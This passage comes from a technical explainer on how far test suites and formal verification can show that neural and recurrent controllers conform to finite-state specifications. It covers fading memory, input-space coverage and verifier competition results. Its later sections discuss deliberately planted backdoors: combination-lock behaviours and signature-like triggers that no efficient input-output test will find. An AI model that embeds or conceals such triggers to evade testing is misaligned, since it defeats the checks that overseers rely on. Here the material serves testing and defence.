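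Small timing errors are harder to include. If the system switches on one step later than A, their outputs differ at that step by the full size of the jump, which is infinite if the outputs are "on" and "off". So a closed loop that switches at a threshold may have no useful η, even if every switch is only a few milliseconds late. The Skorokhod metric also satisfies the triangle inequality, so steps 1 and 3 would still work, but step 2 would need a complete-suite theorem for that metric.

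Testing cannot establish either η or m, so someone has to derive both from knowledge of the plant and the controller. Deshmukh and colleagues consider this extremely difficult for complex models, and impossible by approximate bisimulation when one system is a physical component with unknown dynamics. Samari and colleagues describe methods that use recorded data instead of a model. Some of their guarantees hold only with a stated probability, while others assume a limit on how quickly the dynamics can vary. Conformance would then depend on the same probability or assumption.

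Even with a proof, m can be far too large. The two-room building has a finite approximation with 74,000 states. If its specification had ten states and two inputs, the tester would have to try every sequence of 73,991 inputs, and the number of such sequences has more than 22,000 digits.

Using the 74,000 grid points as the specification's states would reduce k to zero, but those states are not strongly separable. Neighbouring points are about 0.007 degrees apart, and the stability that makes the finite approximation possible also means that real runs starting at those points never move further apart. The approximation stays within η of each run, so its outputs from the two points never differ by more than 2η + 0.007. Strong separability requires a difference of more than 2η + 2t, which is possible only if t is below 0.004 degrees.

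A larger η can reduce m but weakens the result. If a separate proof shows that a room always stays between 20 and 22 degrees, a one-state machine that always outputs 21 is within η = 1 of it. The suite is tiny, but it guarantees only that the temperature is within t + 2 degrees of the specified value, which may already follow from the separate proof. To get both a small η and a manageable m, the engineer needs a system whose outputs depend on only a little of its past, such as a controller with fading memory.

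## How much a neural controller remembers

When a tester runs the controller without its plant, the plant's positions and temperatures don't count as states, so whether "at most m states" is a workable assumption depends only on the controller's memory. Even a small recurrent policy with 64 hidden 32-bit numbers carries 2,048 bits from one step to the next, which can form 2²⁰⁴⁸ patterns, a number with 617 digits.

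Huang and Peleska count only the distinguishable reachable states in m. This can make m much smaller than the number of patterns for an ordinary program. It probably helps much less for a network with real-valued outputs, because a small change in a hidden number usually changes some later output slightly. The tester needs an approximating machine and its error η, as in the previous section, to treat nearly equal states as one.

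Even a little extra memory makes a suite based on counting states too large to run. If a controller should have ten states but also carries one unneeded byte, it can have 10 × 256 = 2,560 states, so k = 2,550. With only two inputs, the tester would have to try 2²⁵⁵¹ sequences from every state of the specification.

### One fault behind one long sequence

The combination lock mentioned earlier, which goes back to Moore, shows why this explosion occurs. Suppose the specification has a single state and always outputs "closed", while a faulty system outputs "open" after a secret code of L inputs. The faulty system has L states, because each correct input moves it one state further and a wrong one sends it back to the start.

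A complete suite must contain all pᴸ possible codes, where p is the number of possible inputs, because a lock whose code is missing from the suite passes every test. Each input completes at most one sequence of length L, so the suite needs at least pᴸ inputs in total.

A recurrent network can easily behave like a lock, since one hidden number is enough to count the correct inputs. Somebody who controls the training data could put one there on purpose. Ordinary training has no obvious reason to create a lock, but it has no reason to remove one either, because a lock that never opens during training has no effect on the training score. (A trigger that consists of a single unusual input is a different problem, which the next section covers.)

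### Why training gives no reason to expect a small m

Chow, one of the inventors of the W-method, thought a limit on the number of states was reasonable if the designers had analysed the specification and constructed the design carefully enough. Vaandrager, Fiterău-Broștean and Melse (2024), in *Completeness of FSM Test Suites Reconsidered*, point out that this argument assumes the tester knows the system's internals. That may be realistic for a hand-written controller, because the programmers chose the variables and a reviewer can ask what each one is for.

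Engineers choose how many hidden numbers a network has, but training determines how the network uses them, so nobody chooses its states directly. Suppose one network discards a sensor reading after two steps, while another keeps a trace of it for a hundred steps. If they give the same outputs on all the training data, they get the same score. So a network that imitates a ten-state specification perfectly in training may have far more than ten states, and the extra ones may affect its outputs on sequences that were not in the training data.

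### Bounding the distance instead of the number

Vaandrager and Melse propose a different fault domain, which limits how far away the system's extra states are rather than how many there are. The tester first chooses a set A of input sequences, normally the state cover of the specification. The main part of the fault domain contains every FSM whose states can all be reached by a sequence from A followed by at most k further inputs.

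A controller with the useless byte can have up to 2,560 states, but whether it is testable depends on what the byte stores. Suppose the controller has four possible inputs and the byte stores the last four it received, at two bits each. Any four inputs overwrite the byte completely, so if the ten-state part works normally, every state is within four inputs of a state that A reaches, and k = 4. The tester has to try 4⁵ = 1,024 sequences from each specification state. If the byte instead counts the steps since the last reset, some states are almost 250 inputs away from any state that A reaches, and there are far too many sequences to try.

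If A has n sequences and includes all their prefixes, and there are p inputs, the largest machine in this part of the fault domain has

n + (1 + p + p² + … + p^(k−1)) × (np − n + 1)

states, for k of at least 1. The n states that A reaches have np outgoing transitions. At least n − 1 of these lead to other states that A reaches, which leaves np − n + 1 that can lead somewhere new. Each new state then has p transitions of its own, and so on for k steps.

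Vaandrager and Melse apply the formula to a model of the TCP server in the FreeBSD 10.2 operating system. The model has 55 states and 13 inputs. With k = 2, the fault domain includes machines with up to 55 + 14 × 661 = 9,309 states. The classical guarantee for k = 2 covers all machines with up to 57 states, and extending it to 9,309 states would require k = 9,254.

The second part of the fault domain contains every machine, of any size, in which two different sequences from A lead to equivalent states. These machines are easy to catch because the two sequences lead the specification to different states, and applying the identifiers shows that the system does not distinguish them. A suite that is complete for both parts is called k-A-complete.

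Every k-A-complete suite is also m-complete in the old sense, with m = n + k, as long as A contains the empty sequence. If a system has at most n + k states and the sequences in A lead to n different ones, at most k states remain. The shortest path from those n states to any remaining state passes only through remaining states and never visits one twice, so it has at most k steps.

### Which methods give the stronger guarantee

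The Wp and HSI methods produce k-A-complete suites without any change, as does the W-method, a special case of Wp. Testers who use these methods therefore already cover the larger fault domain. The H, SPY and SPYH methods do not always produce such suites, and the turnstile is an example of how they can fail.

For k = 1, SPYH gives the five tests *cccp*, *ccpp*, *cppp*, *pcpcp* and *ppp*, where *c* is a coin and *p* a push. They catch every faulty turnstile with at most three states. Vaandrager and Melse describe a faulty turnstile with five states, all within one input of the two states that A = {ε, *c*} reaches. It goes wrong on *cpcp* but passes all five tests. SPYH tests *cpcp* only after an initial push. That is enough for turnstiles with at most three states, but the five-state turnstile responds differently to *cpcp* after a push. The six-test HSI suite for k = 1, given earlier, includes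 *cpcp* and catches the fault, so the SPYH suite is one test shorter but lacks HSI's wider guarantee.

The choice of A also matters, because the tester's assumption is always about distance from that particular set of sequences. Vaandrager and Melse give a three-state specification that a tester can explore either with ε, *a* and *aa* or with ε, *b* and *bb*. A suite built on the second set misses a faulty system in which *a* and *aa* lead to equivalent states, but any 0-A-complete suite for the first set must catch that fault.

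Vaandrager and Melse regard their result as a solution to Hennie's 1964 problem of testing for an appreciable number of extra states. It solves the problem for systems with many extra states that can be reached in a few inputs. A combination lock with a ten-input code requires k = 9, because its last state is nine inputs from the start. The suite still grows exponentially with k.

### Do real faults lie close by?

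Vaandrager and Melse leave open how often real faulty systems belong to their fault domains for a small k. Vaandrager and colleagues had collected some evidence in the earlier version of the work, using 261 state-machine models of programs that implement the secure communication protocols DTLS, TLS, SSH and EDHOC. For each protocol, they chose A by hand, using the normal course of a session and usually a sequence that ends in disconnection. They then measured how far each model's most distant state was from the states that A reaches.

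In 252 of the 261 models, every state was within three inputs of a state that A reaches, and in the other nine the distance was at most six. Some of these models have many extra states. For example, a model of the SSH server BitVise 7.23 has 66 states, of which A reaches 25. A tester would need k = 41 if k counts extra states, but only k = 3 if it measures distance.

All nine exceptions came from buggy programs. The worst was a client in the PionDTLS library. An out-of-order "finished" message should end the connection, but the client continues along a second chain of states parallel to the normal one. Reaching the end of this chain takes six inputs, but the bug shows after two. Vaandrager and colleagues report that suites for k = 3 can detect the bugs behind all nine exceptions. So a system outside the fault domain can still fail the suite, though this isn't guaranteed.

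The measured distances may be too small, because the models came from learning algorithms that interact with a program and use conformance tests to look for missing states. If those tests missed a distant state, the model does not contain it. Vaandrager and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot be sure the models are correct. They also warn that small distances should certainly not be expected in every field, and give control software as an exception. Yang and colleagues studied such software and found components in which early choices restrict the behaviour only much later. Engineers often choose a recurrent policy because it can produce such delayed effects, so the protocol results are weak evidence about neural controllers.

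### The same guarantee with a tolerance

Vaandrager and Melse require outputs to match exactly, while Hierons and Mousavi allow a tolerance but limit the number of states. The argument below combines the two results. It is in neither paper, and three literature searches found no published version. It adapts the second step of a proof for exact outputs in *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning*, which shows that checking each transition is enough once a tester can reach every state of the system.

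Suppose that every two specification states are strongly separable and that the HSI suite uses only strongly separating sequences as identifiers. Let A be the state cover, which has one sequence for each specification state, including the empty sequence for the initial state. Suppose also that the system is deterministic, that it can reach each of its states by some sequence from A followed by at most k inputs, and that it passes every test within tolerance t.

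1. *Each system state matches only one specification state.* Take two sequences, each made up of a sequence from A and at most k + 1 further inputs, that lead the system to the same state. If they led the specification to different states, the suite would follow both with the same strongly separating sequence. The system would respond in the same way both times, so it would fail at least one of the tests.
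2. *The initial states match*, because A contains the empty sequence.
3. *The suite checks every transition.* Take any state of the system and a sequence u, from A plus at most k inputs, that leads there. For every input i, some test begins with u.i, so the system's output for i is within t of the one specified for the matching state. By step 1, the next state of the system matches the next state of the specification.

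On any input sequence, however long, the two machines therefore move through matching states, and every output is within t of the specified one.

The second part of the fault domain also carries over. If two sequences from A lead the system to equivalent states, the system fails a test for the same reason as in step 1. So the HSI suite is k-A-complete with a tolerance, and Hierons and Mousavi's theorem follows as a special case.

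For the thermostat, the twelve tests for k = 2 cover faulty systems with up to 11 states, not just four. Detecting the four-state faulty thermostat still requires k = 2, because its two extra states lie in a row.

Kocsis and colleagues extend k-A-completeness to nondeterministic and weighted automata, using a similar fault domain and exact outputs. Pellen's *k-A-Complete Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines with Timers* extends it to machines that can set timers.

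### Networks that forget

Limiting the distance suits neural networks better than limiting the number of states, because engineers can sometimes calculate how quickly the effect of old inputs on a network's outputs shrinks. A system has fading memory if this effect shrinks towards zero as new inputs arrive.

Suppose that a recurrent policy has real-valued outputs and the following properties:

- whatever inputs it has received, its hidden state is at most a distance of 1 from where it started;
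- if two copies in different hidden states receive the same input, the distance between them at least halves;
- the outputs of two copies that receive the same input differ by no more than their hidden states did.

The hidden states of a copy that has already received many inputs and a fresh copy in the starting state are at most 1 apart. After both receive the same seven inputs, their hidden states are at most 1/128 apart, and their next outputs differ by less than 0.008. To within η = 0.008, the policy therefore behaves like a machine that stores only its last seven inputs. With four possible inputs, this machine has 1 + 4 + 16 + … + 4⁷ = 21,845 states, one for each sequence of up to seven inputs.

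None of these states is more than seven inputs from the initial one, so the tester can run every sequence of up to eight inputs. There are only 87,381 of these, including the empty one, and the tester needs to run just the 65,536 that are not prefixes of others. Testing would be hopeless if the tester set k by counting states, because k would be 21,835 for a ten-state specification.

This is exhaustive testing of short sequences. It needs no state identifiers and does not require the specification's states to be strongly separable. The test results fill in the whole output table of the 21,845-state machine. A program can then compare the outputs of that machine and the specification at every pair of states they can reach together. If no pair of outputs differs by more than t, the policy conforms within t + 0.008 on sequences of any length.

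### Proving how fast a network forgets

The calculation depends on the decay rate, which tests cannot establish. A combination lock resets after each wrong input, so it appears to have a short memory until someone enters the code. The decay rate has to be proved from the weights, for all hidden states and all inputs.

For the simplest recurrent networks this is easy. Such a network computes its next hidden state as

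h′ = tanh(Wh + Ux + b),

where h is the current hidden state, x is the input, W and U are matrices of weights, b is a vector of constants, and tanh is an S-shaped function applied to each number separately. The slope of tanh is never more than 1, so one step multiplies the distance between two hidden states by at most the norm of W, which is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. A computer can calculate the norm almost instantly for a small network. If it is 0.5 or less, the distance at least halves at every step.

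The number of tests also depends on the starting distance. Each of the 64 hidden numbers lies between −1 and 1, so a network that starts at zero can move up to √64 = 8 away from its initial state, not 1. Reducing that distance to 1/128 takes ten halvings, and the tester has to run all 4¹¹ sequences of eleven inputs, about 4.2 million. If the output layer magnifies differences, the tester has to run even more.

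Slower forgetting soon makes the tests impossible. The table assumes a starting distance of 1, four inputs and η = 1/128.

| Distance remaining after each step | Inputs to remember | Sequences to run |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 | 65,536 |
| 70% | 14 | 1.1 billion |
| 80% | 22 | 7 × 10¹³ |
| 90% | 47 | 8 × 10²⁸ |

At ten decisions a second, seven inputs are 0.7 seconds of memory. A policy that needs to remember the last five seconds, or 50 inputs, is beyond the last row. Norm-based bounds are pessimistic, and a network may forget much faster than they imply. A more detailed analysis might prove that it does, but the exponential growth would remain.

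Knowing the network's structure can reduce the number of tests. *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* gives the example of a coffee machine with four inputs, two of which do nothing in the current model. Leaving those two out of the middle part of each test cuts the suite for k = 2 from 112 tests to 12. The paper notes that a tester who sees only inputs and outputs cannot check such an assumption, but an engineer designing a network can build it in. Suppose the network's four inputs are the combinations of readings from two yes-or-no sensors, and only one sensor is connected to the hidden state. Then each of the seven remembered inputs has two relevant values, and the tester needs 2⁷ × 4 = 512 sequences instead of 65,536.

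Physical limits also reduce the number of sequences to test. *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* remarks that a runtime monitor's response to a teleporting car is not worth learning, because cars cannot teleport. If the four inputs are neighbouring speed ranges, and the speed can change by at most one range per step, only 3,194 of the 65,536 eight-input sequences are possible. Leaving sequences out normally breaks the completeness proof, but leaving out the impossible ones is safe here because any eight consecutive inputs from a possible sequence are themselves a possible sequence. The guarantee then covers only input sequences that respect the limit on speed changes.

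### What a forgetful controller cannot do

Some controllers have to remember one thing indefinitely. For example, after an emergency stop, the motor should stay off until someone releases the stop, however long that takes. A policy with fading memory cannot do this from its hidden state alone, because after enough identical inputs it gives nearly the same output whether or not there was an emergency. The comparison with the specification would reveal this failure.

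Rounding the output to a discrete command causes a related problem. If the policy brakes whenever its output exceeds 0.5, a difference of 0.008 can change whether it brakes. The tester would have to show that the output stays more than 0.008 from the threshold on all the short sequences.

An engineer can avoid the first limitation by storing the long-term facts in a small program and using the network for everything else. Suppose the program has ten modes, which depend only on the inputs, and the effect of the network's earlier state halves at each step in every mode. The combined controller then behaves like a machine with up to 169,301 states, to within 0.008. If the sequences in A reach all the program's modes, every state of that machine can be reached within seven inputs from a state that A reaches, so the tolerance result above applies with k = 7.

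The tester runs 10 × 65,536 = 655,360 sequences, each followed by the identifiers of the mode it should lead to. The modes must be strongly separable at a tolerance of t + 0.008, and a pass shows conformance within t + 0.016. The suite is large, but a computer can run it on the software without the plant. The assumption about A is still necessary. If a programming error has created a hidden eleventh mode that only a long input sequence reaches, the suite can miss it, and the tester would have to search for that sequence as for the combination of a lock.

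### Policies with a fixed window

A policy that acts on a fixed window of recent inputs is unaffected by anything older. If the window holds eight inputs, including the current one, the sequences of up to eight inputs determine its behaviour exactly, and η is zero. With four possible inputs there are again 87,381 such sequences, but no one has to prove a decay rate because the bound follows from the architecture.

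The tester can also avoid most of the resets by running a de Bruijn sequence, a single sequence that contains every combination of eight inputs exactly once. With four possible inputs, this takes 65,543 steps. To cover the first seven steps after a reset, when the window is only partly full, the tester still has to run each of the 4⁷ = 16,384 sequences of seven inputs separately. Altogether this takes about 180,000 steps, compared with 524,288 for running all 65,536 sequences of eight inputs separately. At ten steps a second, that is about five hours instead of 15.

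Long windows remain a problem. Even if each input has only two possible values, a simulator that makes a million decisions a second would take 13 days to try every combination in a window of 40 inputs. With four possible values, it would take tens of billions of years.

Before relying on the window, an engineer has to check that nothing else carries information forward. Two common examples are a filter that smooths the sensor readings and a running average that rescales the inputs. Feeding the policy's earlier commands back into the window is less obvious but can be worse, because a policy that receives its last command as input can keep repeating it. This can preserve information indefinitely, even if the window is only two steps long.

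### Controllers that keep learning

Some controllers keep adjusting their weights while in use. Those weights are part of the controller's state, because two copies with the same hidden numbers but different weights can respond differently to the same input.

A controller that updates its weights as it runs has much more to remember. A network with 64 hidden numbers has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights between them. At 32 bits each, these take 131,072 bits, 64 times as many as the hidden state. Limiting the distance does not help much, because after 10,000 small updates the weights may have values that no shorter sequence of updates produces.

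Slow learning is also easy to miss. If each update moves an output slightly in the same direction, the controller can pass every short test and still stop conforming later, like the slow lamp in the previous section.

A learning rule could have fading memory if it constantly pulled the weights back towards fixed values. But learning is meant to last, so the pull would have to be weak. If 99.9% of a difference in the weights remains after each step, the difference takes 4,850 steps to shrink to 1/128 of its size, and sequences that long can't be tested exhaustively.

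It is more practical to freeze the weights, test the controller, and treat each update as a new system that has to pass again. For a small network, testing the 4.2 million sequences of eleven inputs takes about 46 seconds at a million decisions a second. The engineers also have to recalculate the norm after every update, because the updated network may remember for longer.

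## Continuous sensor inputs

A memoryless policy has only one state, so it meets any limit on the number of states. If its specification also has one state, a complete test suite tries every input once. But sensors measure continuous quantities, such as speed and temperature, so nobody can try every input.

The number of possible inputs is finite because a computer stores each reading in a fixed number of bits, so it is occasionally practical to test them all. Many sensors produce 12-bit readings, which have 4,096 possible values. At a million tests a second, a tester can try all combinations of two such readings in 17 seconds, but all combinations of four would take nine years. With 32-bit readings, testing every value from one sensor would take 72 minutes, and testing every combination from two would take more than half a million years.

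The tester can usually try only a tiny fraction of the inputs and needs a reason to believe that the rest would give similar results.

### One test value for many inputs

For a hand-written program, the code can supply the reason. If a program brakes whenever the speed exceeds 130 and uses the speed for nothing else, it must treat 140 and 150 alike. Equivalence-class testing relies on this to replace infinitely many inputs with a finite set. Gleirscher and Peleska (2021), in *Complete Test of Synthesised Safety Supervisors for Robots and Autonomous Systems*, use it for programs that supervise robots. The main steps are:

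1. List the conditions that an input can satisfy, such as "speed above 130".
2. Put two inputs in the same class if they satisfy exactly the same conditions.
3. Treat each class as one input of an FSM, and build a complete suite for that FSM.
4. Replace each class in the suite with an actual value from the class.

If the outputs are formulas, a test can miss a fault because of the value chosen in step 4. For example, if the correct output is 2x and a faulty program computes x², both give 4 at x = 2. Huang and Peleska show how to choose values that avoid this, provided that all the conditions and formulas come from a known finite list.

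In their example, x can be any integer. The conditions are whether x is positive, whether it is even, and whether it lies strictly between −10 and 10. The possible output formulas are 0, x, x², 2x and x + 1. The conditions divide the integers into eight classes, but four test values are enough:

| Test value | Positive? | Even? | Between −10 and 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −11 | no | no | no |
| −2 | no | yes | yes |
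| 7 | yes | no | yes |
| 14 | yes | yes | no |

The five formulas give five different outputs at each of these values. Any two answers that can occur together, such as "positive" and "even", also occur together in at least one row. Pairs are enough because, at each step, one condition determines the specification's behavior and one determines the system's.

For instance, after a positive first input, the specification returns the next number unchanged if it is even and adds 1 if it is odd. A faulty program instead adds 1 if the number is positive. The sequence 7, 14 exposes the fault because the second output is 15 rather than 14.

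To prove that such test values are always enough, Huang and Peleska take any input sequence and replace each input with a test value that satisfies the same conditions the original input met in the specification and the system at that step. Both machines then follow the same transitions as before. If the two output formulas differ anywhere that both conditions hold, they differ at the test value. So if the machines' outputs agree on the new sequence, the formulas agree wherever both conditions hold, and the outputs also agree on the original sequence. A complete suite that uses only the test values therefore covers every input.

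This proof requires outputs to match exactly. Suppose the specified output is 2x, the system computes 2.1x, and the tolerance is 0.5. A test at x = 1 passes, but at x = 9 the output is off by 0.9, which exceeds the tolerance. The tester therefore has to choose, for each pair of conditions and formulas, the input at which the formulas differ most. If such an input always exists, the replacement argument still works. Hierons and Mousavi's theorem then gives the complete suite, as long as sequences of the chosen inputs strongly separate the specification's states. Neither paper contains this combined argument.

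### Written conditions and learned boundaries

Equivalence-class testing requires the tester to know the conditions that define the classes. For ordinary code, engineers can read these conditions in the source. *Inferring Equivalence Classes from Legacy Undocumented Embedded Binaries for ISO 26262-Compliant Testing* (2026) recovers classes from the branches in compiled programs that have no documentation.

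A trained network has no written conditions; its weights determine where its behaviour changes. The boundary between braking and not braking can depend on all the sensors at once, and the network can brake in small regions of the input space where no engineer would expect it to. Two speeds in the same class in the specification may then produce different commands, so testing one gives little evidence about the other.

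One could try to read the conditions from the weights. The most common type of artificial neuron, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), outputs a weighted sum of its inputs if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. As long as no neuron switches between these two cases, the network's output is a linear formula. A ReLU network therefore does have classes, one for each pattern of active and inactive neurons, but there are far too many. A small network with 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, patterns. Most can never occur, but even a single layer of 300 neurons with five inputs could produce about 20 billion.

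*Second Generation Model-based Testing* (Peleska, 2019) argues that how well a test strategy works depends partly on how engineers developed the system, so strategies that work for conventional systems may not work for autonomous ones.

### Limiting how fast the output changes

Many networks respond smoothly, and a tester can use this instead of classes. Suppose every reading lies between 0 and 1, and the output changes at most 10 times as much as the reading that changes most (a Lipschitz constant of 10). If the tester allows 0.1 of slack on top of the tolerance, every possible input has to lie within 0.01 of a tested one. Each test value covers 0.01 on either side, so each sensor needs 50 values, and the tester has to try every combination.

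| Sensors | Inputs to test | Time at a million tests a second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,500 | under a second |
| 4 | 6.25 million | 6 seconds |
| 6 | 16 billion | 4 hours |
| 8 | 3.9 × 10¹³ | 15 months |
| 10 | 9.8 × 10¹⁶ | 3,100 years |

If the controller's output is within t of the specified output at every tested input, it is within t + 0.1 everywhere, as long as the specification gives the same output for all the inputs that one test covers. If the specified output also varies across those inputs, its rate of change must be added to the controller's. If each rate is at most 10, each sensor needs 100 test values to keep the 0.1 margin, so four sensors need 100 million tests.

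Ruling out only large errors takes far fewer tests. With a slack of 1 instead of 0.1, five values per sensor are enough, so ten sensors need fewer than 10 million tests.

Testing cannot establish the limit of 10, because a narrow spike in the controller's output between two tested inputs would not affect the output at either. Engineers can calculate a limit by multiplying the norms of the layers' weight matrices, but the result is often much too high. Using a calculated limit of 100 instead of 10 would make the test for four sensors 10,000 times as long.

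If a controller picks from a few commands, its output jumps from one command to another, so there is no limit on how fast the output changes with the input. The tester can instead check the scores the controller uses to choose a command. For example, if no score changes by more than 0.1 between a tested input and its neighbours, and the best command leads by more than 0.2 at the tested input, the controller picks the same command at the neighbours. The lead is smaller near a boundary between two commands, so the specification should allow either command there.

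Another option is to round each reading to one of 50 values before it reaches the network. With four sensors, the network then has 6.25 million possible inputs. Testing them all takes six seconds and requires no limit on the rate of change. However, the controller does not respond to small changes in its readings, and its commands may jump when a reading crosses from one rounded value to the next.

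Memory increases all these numbers, because the tester then has to try sequences of inputs. For example, a recurrent policy might halve any difference in its hidden state at each step, so that eight inputs are enough to predict its output closely. Replacing a reading with the nearest test value now also disturbs the hidden state. If the immediate effect on the output is at most 10 times the rounding error and halves at each later step, the errors from all steps add up to at most 10 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 20 times the largest rounding error. To keep the total within 0.1, the tester needs 100 values per sensor. One sensor then requires 100⁸ = 10¹⁶ sequences, which take over 300 years to run at a million sequences a second, and four sensors require 10⁶⁴ sequences.

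### Proving bounds from the weights

A tester has to assume that untested inputs behave like the tested ones, but network verification can prove this assumption by using the network's weights to calculate the possible outputs over a whole region of inputs.

For example, suppose a network has one input x between 0 and 1. Its two ReLU neurons compute

a = max(0, x − 0.5) and b = max(0, 0.5 − x),

and its output is a + b. We want to prove that the output never exceeds 0.6. Since x lies between 0 and 1, a and b each lie between 0 and 0.5, so the output is at most 1. This is not good enough, because it ignores the fact that a and b cannot both be large. So we split the region at x = 0.5. In the lower half a is 0 and b is at most 0.5, and in the upper half it is the other way round. The output is therefore at most 0.5 for every x, and two short calculations have covered infinitely many inputs.

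The best tools use the same strategy, known as branch and bound, with tighter bounds. They bound each neuron above and below by linear functions of the inputs rather than by a fixed range, which preserves some of the connection between a and b. If the bounds are too loose, the tool splits the region or considers the cases where a neuron is active and inactive separately. It continues until it finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time.

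A memoryless policy conforms if a tool proves, for every region of the specification, that the policy's output stays within t of the specified output. Such a proof can replace the entire test suite.

Verification can also help when a written program selects a mode and a network computes the command. The tester divides the inputs into classes by the program's conditions. If a tool proves that, in every mode, the commands for all inputs in a class stay within η of the command for that class's test value, the replacement argument above applies with a tolerance. When the specification gives one output per class, a controller whose commands stay within t of the specified outputs throughout a complete suite of test values conforms within t + η on every input. The suite checks the program and its limited number of states, and the proof covers the network.

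### What current tools can prove

The tools compete every year at VNN-COMP, which tests them on questions about specific networks. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and eleven in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The table shows some of the 2026 results of the winner, α,β-CROWN.

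| Questions about | Inputs | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Aircraft taxiing (LinearizeNN) | 4 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Safety in simple control tasks (cersyve) | 2 to 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Stability of a simulated quadrotor | 6 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image classifiers, questions chosen to be hard | 3,072 or more | 27 | 11 | 22 |
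| Traffic-sign recognition | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Controllers with a handful of inputs are now practical to verify. Some ACAS Xu questions originally took days or were never finished, and the 2026 rules allowed 116 seconds for each. The cersyve questions cover every state within the limits of each task, and their networks include both the policy and the plant's dynamics.

The taxiing questions come closest to conformance with a tolerance, because each concerns whether a network's steering command stays within a fixed margin of a linear formula throughout a region. The original controller steers from camera images. For an earlier paper, Katz, Corso and colleagues put an image generator in front of it, and the questions use this combined network. Its inputs are the aircraft's position and heading and two numbers that vary the surroundings. The proofs cover only images that the generator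 can produce.

The questions about image classifiers are much more limited, typically whether tiny changes to the pixels of one picture can change the network's answer. Even a perfect score on them would not show that a network recognises every stop sign, and nobody knows how to write that requirement as a condition on pixels. The number of weights is less of an obstacle, since α,β-CROWN also answered all 18 questions about a network with 138 million weights.

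A verifier can also be wrong. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer, and the runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to output proofs that another program could check.

Rounding in the computer's arithmetic causes subtler problems. Many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds after every operation. In 50 questions about adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and Vibecheck reported 17 counterexamples. These total 51, so the tools must have disagreed at least once. Neither lost points, probably because a rule tolerates counterexamples that miss the required output by up to 0.0001. An engineer can avoid such borderline cases by proving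 a slightly stricter tolerance than the controller needs.

One entrant, SobolBox, only samples inputs and searches near the most extreme outputs. It answered all 60 taxiing questions correctly but got two of the 21 questions about image generators wrong. Its developer describes its "safe" verdicts as high-confidence but unsound, because samples can miss the worst case.

### Sampling obstacles for a freight train

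A grid is infeasible for camera images, and current proofs cover only small changes to single images. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) combine classes with statistics instead. Their system is for unstaffed freight trains running at up to 120 kilometres an hour and includes a neural network that classifies each camera image as showing an obstacle or not.

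One proposal is to calculate the classes from the network itself. Two images that the network classifies as obstacles belong to the same class if one can be gradually changed into the other without changing the network's output. The images classified as obstacles then form separate regions, each of which is one class.

The tester draws random obstacle images from a large database until every known class has turned up. This is a version of the coupon collector's problem, which is to work out how many packets someone has to buy to get every type of coupon. With 100 equally common classes, the tester needs 519 images on average, and more if some classes are rare. Repeating the process gives an estimate of each class's probability.

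Suppose another type of obstacle appears with probability p, and the network always misses it. The tester calculates how many images they need to sample to see every class, including this one, with high probability. If this type does not appear in that many images, the tester concludes with the chosen confidence that it does not exist.

This conclusion covers only gaps with probability at least p. Gleirscher and colleagues offer the method as an alternative to counting errors, which takes too many images when errors are rare, but their method has the same problem. An obstacle type with a one-in-a-million probability takes 4.6 million images to catch with a 99% chance, as does any failure that rare, and waiting for all the other classes as well can only increase the number.

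The method also assumes that the draws are independent and that the database represents the obstacles trains will meet. Cameras tend to record long series of nearly identical pictures, and drawing more images will never turn up an obstacle that nobody has photographed. Gleirscher and colleagues do not report a trial of the test, and they leave a detailed estimate of the resources it would need to future work.

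The paper's risk calculation pairs the network with a conventional image-processing program and assumes, based on the literature, that each misses 4% of obstacles. The pair reports an obstacle if either does, so it misses 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.16%. With three such pairs, and two obstacles or cases of degraded data a day, the train's system would fail to detect something dangerous 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ times an hour. The paper treats 10⁻⁷ as the tolerable limit.

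Multiplying the error rates is valid only if all six detectors fail independently. If more than about one obstacle in 800,000 is invisible to all six, perhaps because it has the same colour as the track, the train exceeds the limit. Gleirscher and colleagues suggest checking independence by comparing the pixels that the two detectors in a pair relied on. Ruling out such a rare shared failure directly would take almost four million independent images.

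### Triggers that no efficient test will find

Gaps in the training data are accidental, but someone can also deliberately train a network to misbehave when it receives one particular input. Such a trigger needs no memory, unlike the code of a combination lock, so a limit on the number of states does not rule it out.

Ordinary searches can easily miss planted faults. For VNN-COMP 2026, the α,β-CROWN team supplied 60 questions, some with counterexamples designed to escape standard searches. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that repeatedly adjusts an input to make the output worse, found no counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found 45 and Vibecheck 39, because they also analyse the network's weights.

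Analysing the weights does not always work either, since a network can encode a logical puzzle. Another 100 questions at the competition used networks built from logical formulas with up to 100 true-or-false variables. Half of the formulas had a solution. Four tools answered all 100 questions correctly. SobolBox found 49 of the 50 solutions by sampling, but could not prove for any of the other formulas that no solution exists. These formulas are small, but no known method solves all larger ones quickly.

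Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that an attacker who trains a network can hide a trigger in it. The trigger works like a digital signature, which is easy to check but practically impossible to forge without a secret key. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test that uses only inputs and outputs will find even one input on which the altered network differs from the original.

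A tester who can try every input will find any hidden trigger. The six-second test does this for four sensors with readings rounded to 50 values, which allow too few inputs to hide a signature. A camera image can easily hide one, so the tester also needs to know who trained the network and who could have altered it.

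## Extracting a finite machine from a recurrent policy, or verifying the policy directly

Most of the network proofs in the previous section concern networks without memory. A recurrent policy's next action also depends on its hidden state. Engineers can either extract a finite state machine from the policy and analyse that, or analyse the network with its hidden state included.

### How hidden vectors become states

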